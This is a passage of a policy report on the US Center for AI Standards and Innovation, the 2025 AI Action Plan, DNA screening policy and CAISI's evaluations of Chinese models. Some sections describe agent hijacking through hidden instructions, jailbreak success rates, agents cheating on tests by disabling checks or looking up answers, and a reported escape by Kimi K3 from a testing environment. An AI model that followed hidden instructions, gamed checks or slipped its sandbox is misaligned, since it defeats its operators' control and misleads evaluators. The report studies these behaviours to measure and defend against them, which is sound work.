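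Lutnick's remarks that evening partly support Carson's view. At an awards event in Washington, he described a place where people could "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him imagining customers asking "Is this a safe model?" He then promised that the government wouldn't regulate AI. So he was willing to talk about safety as long as it came with voluntary testing. At his confirmation hearing earlier that year, he had proposed the same "light-touch" approach, based on NIST's voluntary cybersecurity standards.

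Two trade groups also responded favorably. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the emphasis on voluntary testing and, like Carson, asked for enough resources. The Business Software Alliance looked forward to learning more details of CAISI's work.

Others saw a real change. The day after the announcement, Carvão (2025), a technology policy researcher at Harvard, wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from standards and to hold AI systems to national security standards. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a shift towards national security and deregulation.

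A month later Carvão and colleagues went further, calling the new name a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". In their account, AISI had stood for reducing long-term risk and for public accountability, while CAISI put speed and competitiveness first. They noted that OpenAI had proposed in March to turn AISI into a "front door" to the government for AI companies. That proposal resembles CAISI's role as industry's main contact, but the 2024 memorandum had already given AISI much the same role.

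In an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI action plan, about 94% of the civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of the submissions from large technology companies favored faster development with fewer restrictions. These figures show that the two groups differed, but they are weaker evidence about CAISI, because the commenters weren't a random sample of the public and were responding to a different document.

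Carson is more convincing on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, because all three stayed on the list and the method of testing hardly changed. Carvão and colleagues are right that the institute's purpose changed, especially in its new duties on foreign competition and regulation, but they overstate its earlier concern with long-term risk, judging by its published tests. The June statement removed AISI's written mandate on loss of control, which the institute had barely begun to use.

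The statement didn't settle how much money CAISI would get. Axios had suggested in May that resources would be a better sign of the administration's priorities than the name, and at the time the administration was proposing cuts to NIST's budget. ARI pointed out that the president's budget outline would maintain funding for AI research, but that category is much broader than model testing.

In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations that had advised AISI on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups for the renamed NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. One covers chemical and biological security, and another covers bias and the limitations of generative tools, so NIST hadn't abandoned bias as a subject.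 None of the six is specifically about loss of control, though the groups on testing and on risks and impacts could address it.

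## America's AI Action Plan, July 2025

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out CAISI's tasks. The plan assigns work to most of the executive branch, while his statement covered only CAISI, a small office. It repeats much of what he had asked of CAISI and adds items on synthetic DNA, infrastructure and incident response. It also reintroduces the word "control", which was absent from his list of tasks, in a passage about research.

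### Where the risk passages sit

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The White House said the plan has over 90 actions, according to the government news site ExecutiveGov. The copy in AGORA has 103 bulleted items. Eighteen are in the six sections closest to the priority domains. These sections cover frontier model risks, biosecurity, infrastructure cybersecurity, secure design, incident response, and AI interpretability and control. Most of the other items concern subjects such as data center permits, the power grid, worker training, scientific datasets, the government's own use of AI, and chip exports.

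Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. Besides setting out principles on American workers and ideological bias, they wrote that the country must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing its technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Unforeseen risks could include loss of control, but the closest action in the plan is to test frontier models for national security risks, and the examples given for that action don't include loss of control.

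The table lists the main risk items. None of them has a deadline or a sum of money attached.

| Subject | Lead agency | Main actions | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model risks | CAISI | Evaluate American models with their developers; assess adversaries' systems | Published evaluations |
| Biosecurity | White House science office for data sharing; none named for the screening rule | Require screening of synthetic DNA orders; help suppliers share data on suspicious customers | A binding policy |
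| Critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Set up a center for sharing AI threat information; issue guidance | A working center |
| Secure design | Defense Department; Director of National Intelligence | Update military AI frameworks; publish an intelligence standard on AI assurance | The standard, if unclassified |
| Incident response | NIST, with others | Add AI to response standards and federal playbooks | Revised playbooks |
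| Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Launch a technology development program | A program announcement |
| Political content of Chinese models | CAISI | Research and, where appropriate, publish evaluations | Published evaluations |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Remove references to three subjects | A revised framework |

The plan could not appropriate money, but it could have pointed to existing funds for its risk items, as it did for other subjects. The item on retraining workers tells the Labor Department to use available discretionary funding, and the one on manufacturing names several grant programs and legal authorities, but the risk items do neither.

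### Testing frontier models

The plan addresses testing mainly near the end, under Pillar III, where it warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" through cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and new security vulnerabilities. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers," who are not required to take part, and with agencies that specialize in weapons and hacking.

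The plan justifies this testing partly as a way to anticipate foreign threats. Because the United States leads in AI, the dangers found in American models are likely to appear soon in those of its adversaries. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the plan does not mention testing models before release or recommending that developers make changes. Testing after release could still help defense officials anticipate foreign threats.

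The "E" in CBRNE adds explosives to the weapons that Executive Order 14110 had listed. The plan doesn't explain the addition, and none of its items deals with explosives separately. Explosives are an odd fit with the rest of the list because a bomb usually does far less damage than a nuclear weapon or an engineered pathogen might. A model may also give an attacker less help, since basic information about explosives is easier to find. But people attempt bombings more often than biological attacks, so investigators are more likely to come across a real case of misuse, which makes the harm easier to demonstrate.

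The plan's list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Lutnick's examples had left out. The 2024 memorandum still required the Department of Energy to test AI models for nuclear risks, while the plan recommended that CAISI lead a wider effort with help from specialists elsewhere.

System autonomy is absent from the list of risks, as it had been in June, though the list is open-ended. "Novel security vulnerabilities" might be stretched to cover a model that gets around its own monitoring, but more likely refers to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

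The passage on foreign systems closely follows CAISI's June mandate, including the search for backdoors. The plan separately recommends hiring leading AI researchers at NIST, CAISI, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the intelligence agencies. It also recommends that CAISI build and maintain national security evaluations with other agencies and research institutions. The biosecurity section repeats the recommendation on evaluations word for word, which may show that officials especially wanted biological tests or may be a drafting error.

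### Chinese models and NIST's risk framework

The plan's section on free speech, separate from its security passages, contains two items that affect CAISI and NIST. One asks CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. Testers can easily demonstrate this by asking a model about a banned subject and recording its answer. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models.

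Censorship isn't one of the priority domains, although a model that repeats a foreign government's views could be a security concern if many people relied on it. For American models, the plan addresses political bias through government purchasing rules that would require developers to ensure their systems are objective.

The other item directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to finding and managing the risks of an organization's AI systems. The revision would narrow federal guidance on social harms but would not change guidance on weapons, hacking or loss of control, so it is not evidence that officials had turned away from risks that are hard to demonstrate.

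### Infrastructure, secure design and incidents

The plan treats AI both as a tool for defending critical infrastructure and as a new weak point in it. Many operators of power or water systems have little money for security, and AI tools could help them find flaws before attackers do. But attackers can also target AI systems, for example by corrupting the data used to train a system that monitors a water plant, or by altering its inputs so that it misses a dangerous reading.

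Homeland Security is to work with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Similar centers already exist in sectors such as banking and electricity, where members warn one another about attacks. Homeland Security is also to issue guidance for companies on AI-specific threats, and federal agencies are to share vulnerabilities they know about.

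These proposals are less demanding than the yearly risk assessments and partly mandatory guidelines that Executive Order 14110 called for. The plan relies on guidance and information sharing, which may be enough for operators who want help but puts no additional pressure on those who ignore the advice.

The secure-design section mainly covers systems the government buys or builds. The Defense Department is to keep updating its guidance on responsible and generative AI. The Director of National Intelligence is to publish a standard on AI assurance, which means establishing that a system is secure and works as intended.

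A separate section on incident response addresses the risk that AI systems may fail and disrupt critical services. NIST and CAISI are to work with industry so that response teams have standards, methods and equipment suited to AI, including "fly-away kits", portable gear that specialists take to the site of an incident. The plan also recommends changing the playbooks that CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, publishes for federal agencies, to require an agency's security chief to consult its AI and privacy officials, CAISI and others as appropriate.

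If an agency's AI assistant started deleting files, a security team following an ordinary playbook would probably look for an intruder. Someone who understands the model might notice that the assistant had misread an instruction or was pursuing its task in an unexpected way. The section doesn't mention models that act against their operators, but its wording is broad enough to include them. NIST presented its October 2026 guidance on control incidents as a step under the plan.

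### Control as a research problem

Control remained part of federal AI policy in July 2025. Under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", the plan recommends a DARPA-led technology development program on all three, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. It also recommends making these subjects priorities in the next national strategy for AI research.

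The plan explicitly mentions control, unlike the passage in the 2024 memorandum that told eight agencies to prioritize AI safety research. It also formally reconnects CAISI to the subject, which Lutnick's statement had not done.

The plan justifies the research on grounds of reliability. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behavior is hard to predict, which makes it hard to use in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". This passage does not mention models deceiving their overseers or resisting shutdown, and the phrase "AI safety" does not appear anywhere in AGORA's copy of the text.

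A program with this aim could still produce knowledge that helps prevent loss of control. A model that identifies vehicles correctly in summer but not in snow is unpredictable, and so is one that behaves well during trials but differently in use. Better ways to examine a model's internal workings might help with both problems. Researchers could reasonably accept funding for work on military reliability and also make progress on deception.

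Even if DARPA funded a reliable method for detecting hidden behavior, the plan would not tell anyone to apply it to the next frontier model before release. CAISI, a partner in the research and the lead agency for testing, could choose to do so. Nothing in the plan replaces the 2024 memorandum's order to test frontier models for autonomous malicious behavior.

The same section proposes a hackathon to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners would invite people from American universities to take part. The plan doesn't define "use control". In nuclear weapons work, the term refers to features that prevent unauthorized people from using a weapon. It may have a similar meaning here, since the Energy and Defense departments would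 both be involved. If so, the hackathon would test control over who uses a system more than control over the system itself.

The plan is closest in approach to the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, which also treats control as a quality the government needs in the AI it uses.

### Screening synthetic DNA, 2024 to 2026

The plan's most forceful recommendation on risk is in its biosecurity section. The plan recommends that the government "require" every institution with federal science funding to use DNA suppliers and equipment with robust screening and customer checks, and that it enforce this rather than rely on voluntary statements.

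DNA suppliers are a useful checkpoint because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, companies that make DNA or RNA to order screen requests by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer seems suspicious. They then fill, delay or reject the order. Laboratories can avoid outside suppliers by making DNA themselves on a benchtop synthesizer.

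The value of this checkpoint doesn't depend much on how dangerous AI models already are. In a 2025 trial, AI models often gave incorrect advice to novices working in a laboratory, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but an attacker would still need the material.

#### The 2024 framework

The health department issued the first comprehensive federal guidance on screening in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The guidance was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that industry turned it into standards and updated them in 2017, and that the government finalized revised guidance in 2023.

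Executive Order 14110 led to a stronger approach, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released on 29 April 2024. The framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. Researchers with such funding could buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the rules, but the government relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance.

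A stricter stage was due on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Before then, an interagency group chosen by OSTP was to assess the science, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*. The requirement matters more as AI improves, because a design tool might produce a harmful sequence that looks unlike any known pathogen.

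#### The May 2025 order and the action plan

On 5 May 2025, before the action plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework for gene synthesis screening by early August. It also called for proposals for new laws within 180 days (about 1 November). ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed the call for proposals because ARI thought Congress should extend screening beyond federally funded research.

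The action plan appeared about two weeks before the August deadline, which passed without a new framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the path after the May order as uncertain. In September 2026, ASPR's page still listed a replacement as forthcoming. ChinaTalk commented that after the administration promised something more enforceable, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar".

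Pressure for a rule grew in 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June open letter calling for mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies' support matters because they would bear much of the cost, though firms that already screen would gain if their competitors had to screen too.

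In July the White House issued a broader policy on high-risk biological research that calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). However, DNA suppliers still lacked instructions for October. Eleven days before the stricter stage of the old framework was due, Ram (2026) wrote in the commentary *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

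#### The November 2026 policy

The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It was 15 months late by the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.)

The new system divides the work among several bodies:

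1. NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and verifies the screeners, which are the services that check orders.
2. A supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, through a verified screener. It also checks who the customer is and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve.
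4. The health department, with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of suppliers that meet the requirements, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.
5. Institutions with federal life sciences funding buy only from suppliers on that list.

The table compares the policy with the framework it replaced and the plan's recommendation.

| Feature | 2024 framework | July 2025 plan | November 2026 policy |
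|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Institutions with federal funding for scientific research | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Who checks the screening | Mainly suppliers themselves | An enforcement mechanism, not described | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | Covers synthesis tools | Machines must refuse jobs that no verified screener has authorized, with limited offline exceptions |
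| Penalties | Tied to funding | Not specified | Immediate loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility |
| Full effect | Stricter stage due October 2026 | No date | October 2027 |

The policy carries out the plan's main recommendation. It replaces self-attestation with verification and lets one researcher's violation count against a whole institution. It is somewhat narrower than the plan, which referred to science funding in general.

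It is less clear that the policy meets the plan's other request, a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Reports to the FBI could help an investigation, but a supplier wouldn't necessarily learn from them that a competitor had just rejected the same person.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but saw a related weakness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. He warned that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short orders placed with different companies. No single company would then see the whole sequence. Data sharing could help if it covered orders below the 50-nucleotide limit.

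Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require them to. She also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, although he was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work quickly. NTI notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

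Foreign suppliers may matter more than old machines. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer could order from a country with weaker checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could still spread abroad, because foreign companies want access to the American market. This incentive will be weak for a supplier with no federally funded customers.

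Private buyers are the largest remaining domestic gap. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law that covers every supplier selling to American customers. A law would also be harder for a later administration to undo.

### Whether a recommendation is a priority

The plan's introduction describes its contents as both "clear policy goals for near-term execution" and "policy recommendations". The law firm Loeb & Loeb wrote in *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) that the plan mainly sets out high-level recommendations and gives some insight into the administration's priorities. In a White House release (2025), Rubio said that the goals "set expectations for the Federal Government".

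Both descriptions can be right, since agency heads usually try to meet a president's expectations. But the plan's risk items have no deadlines or budgets, so they are weaker evidence of priority than the tasks with deadlines in Executive Order 14110 or the 2024 memorandum.

Still, a deadline does not guarantee timely action. In the DNA case, the White House missed the deadline in Executive Order 14292 by more than a year. The replacement came after AI companies, DNA manufacturers and members of Congress had pressed for screening rules, and their pressure may have mattered as much as either document.

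By late 2026, at least four of the plan's items had led to public results. NIST had relaunched its AI consortium without "Safety" in the name, a word the plan had already left out. CAISI had published model evaluations, NIST had issued guidance on control incidents, and the White House had replaced the DNA screening framework. The agencies already had the power to act in each case, and an executive order required action on DNA screening. The plan probably helped officials choose among actions they could already take.

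The wording of the plan's items may be a better guide to its emphasis than their lack of deadlines. The plan calls for a DNA screening requirement and a way to enforce it. For AI control, it calls for a research program and a hackathon, and doesn't require agencies to publish their progress on either.

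## What CAISI evaluated in 2025 and 2026

CAISI's publications show part of its work. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five evaluations of particular models, the last with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five examined Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison.

| Models evaluated | Published | Main comparison models | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
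| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | General ability, hacking, resistance to attack, refusals, censorship, cost, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, the three DeepSeek models | General ability, hacking, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | General ability, hacking, cost |
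| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, hacking, resistance to attack, refusals on hacking and biology |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, leading American models | Hacking, refusals on hacking |

OpenAI makes the GPT models and gpt-oss, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers let anyone download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. (Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, planned to release Kimi K3's parameters a few days after the evaluation came out.)

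### The first DeepSeek report

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares American models with three Chinese models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every one. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also tested how well the models resisted attackers. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered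 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Other findings concerned competition and politics more than severe harm. One American model could match V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

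Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political "hit piece". He develops AI models without built-in refusals, so he has a stake in the question. He made four main complaints about the method:

- Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders couldn't check the results.
- The report left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which might be just as easy to jailbreak.
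- CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not for American bias.
- The report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which sends nothing.

The second complaint is only partly right, because gpt-oss is an American open-weight model. The third is fair, although the action plan had called for CAISI to check only Chinese models for political bias. Private benchmarks prevent outsiders from repeating a test, but they also prevent developers from training a model on the answers. On the fourth, CAISI said in its later reports that it ran the DeepSeek and GLM models on its own cloud servers, so those results describe the models and not the Chinese companies' apps.

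Hartford also stressed that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or hidden data collection. In his June statement, Lutnick had told CAISI to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems. CAISI instead published evidence that the models were easy to manipulate and politically slanted. Lutnick's comment on the results, that "American AI dominates", made it easier for critics to dismiss the report as industrial policy.

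### Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems, it scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. CAISI called the improvement in hacking modest, which fits the Cybench result better than the CVE-Bench result.

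In CAISI's test, Kimi K2's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. These findings are useful to trade officials but have little bearing on any of the priority domains.

For the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI (2026) combined many benchmarks into one score with a method from school examinations, item response theory. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

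pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93% chance.

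CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was close to models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on several mathematics and science benchmarks, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, and 32% to 71% on hacking problems. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the problems. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance.

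That answers the suspicion of cherry-picking, but the formula still uses one number to describe a model's ability at everything. It therefore fits poorly when a model is excellent at mathematics and bad at hacking. CAISI also gave each of its five domains equal weight, so someone who cared only about hacking would measure a different lag.

In its V4 report, CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this result even though it was unfavorable to American companies, which suggests that its purpose was not only to discredit Chinese AI.

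### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished evaluating the model on 8 July and published the evaluation on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025. In hacking, it was similar to an American model from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

The main hacking test was ExploitBench. A model receives a version of V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and a model earns credit for each stage it reaches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

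The results on safeguards were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated bad purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. It did so less often than the other Chinese models tested.
- None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Under repeated attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

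The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show uplift. CAISI also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, so these results show the least that a determined person could get from the model.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI left on the filters that American companies put around their models. It tested GLM-5.2 without such filters because someone running a downloaded copy wouldn't have them. The comparison is realistic for a company choosing a model, but less useful for judging how carefully Z.ai trained GLM-5.2.

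A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's report six days earlier had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points between reports mean little. There was a much larger gap in how often models gained the ability to run any code they chose on the target, the most serious outcome in this kind of attack. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

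The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. In one attempt out of ten, Kimi K3 completed the attack by itself. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

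This is the closest any of the five evaluations came to covering system autonomy. The model planned and carried out a long attack without help, but the testers had told it to. They didn't report testing whether Kimi K3 would go beyond its instructions. In August the model escaped a third party's testing environment and got onto the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China.

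AISI's 2024 tests included tasks on improving machine-learning programs, the part of its testing most relevant to loss of control. The benchmarks listed in CAISI's four later reports don't include such tasks, and NIST's summary of the first report doesn't mention any. On this evidence, the published testing became narrower. But CAISI designed these reports to compare Chinese and American models, and it may have run other tests on American models in private.

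### Agreements with American developers

CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their models' safeguards, and described its work with American developers as a task from the action plan. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI would test models before release and had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and the action plan.

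The xAI agreement followed an earlier one with AISI. Elon Musk's company had signed up by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), while Musk's government cost-cutting team was threatening AISI's future.

Neither Lutnick's statement nor the plan mentioned testing before release, but the May agreements restored it. CAISI may also be testing for autonomy, even though neither text mentions it. Outsiders can't tell, because CAISI hasn't published results from these tests comparable to AISI's 2024 reports on Claude and o1.

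### Guidance and the security of agents

The table sorts CAISI's other work by subject. Much of it comes from NIST's list of the center's news.

| Work | Subject | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic | Safeguards | Mainly misuse |
| DualChem, with Scale AI | Chemistry questions with harmful uses | Chemical misuse |
| Agent hijacking competition | Attacks on AI agents | Outside the three misuse domains; security of AI systems |
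| Study of cheating in evaluations | Agents that solve a task in unintended ways | Outside misuse; bears on control |
| Agent standards initiative | Agents that work securely and with one another | Outside misuse; could bear on control |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for model evaluations | Useful in any domain |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Problems that arise after deployment | Useful in any domain |
| Agreement with the General Services Administration | Evaluating AI before agencies buy it | Government use |

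About half of this work falls outside cyber, biological and chemical misuse, with particular attention to agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on every model. More capable models weren't always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round.

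In a hijacking, the operator loses control of the agent to another person. Better defenses against hijacking would not necessarily help with an agent that departs from its instructions without an attacker.

In November 2025, NIST reported that CAISI had built a tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating, meaning cases where agents had succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the test. Some had looked up the answers to hacking problems online. Others had crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. On programming tasks, some had disabled the checks meant to show whether their code worked.

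In at least 4.8% of the records from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded by cheating. On two other benchmarks, the minimum rate for each kind of cheating ranged from 0.1% to 0.3%. The true rates could be higher because the detection tool may have missed some cases. CAISI advised other testers to read the full record of what an agent did, close loopholes, and state the rules clearly.

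CAISI treated cheating as a measurement problem because it makes scores misleading. But an agent that disables a check to pass it is also doing something its operator didn't want, without a malicious user telling it to. Unclear instructions may have been part of the cause, so the study doesn't show how often a model would do this against a clear prohibition. The study is evidence that CAISI could still work on unwanted model behavior five months after Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", as long as it had records that demonstrated the behavior. This supports the broader reading of that phrase, under which any harm that a test can show counts.

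A year later, AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. He said that looking only at the final result can hide a serious mistake made along the way (AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). CAISI's tool was an early attempt at the kind of step-by-step review he had in mind.

### DualChem, October 2026

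The work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, began with an agreement signed in February 2025. At the time, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* suggested that the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, but the first benchmark, DualChem, covers chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Chemistry is on Lutnick's list, and this is one of the few cases where the public can see the testing body choose between domains.

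DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning how to make them. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Each question has both legitimate and harmful uses. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without understanding the chemistry. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

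Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question's harmful uses were, and they usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

That last result isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask how to make a compound have an ordinary reason, and a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, but saw no such pattern.

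Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The team tested models on their own rather than comparing novices with and without a model, so the results don't measure uplift directly. A model that scored 50% could still provide a lot of uplift if that half included the step where novices usually get stuck.

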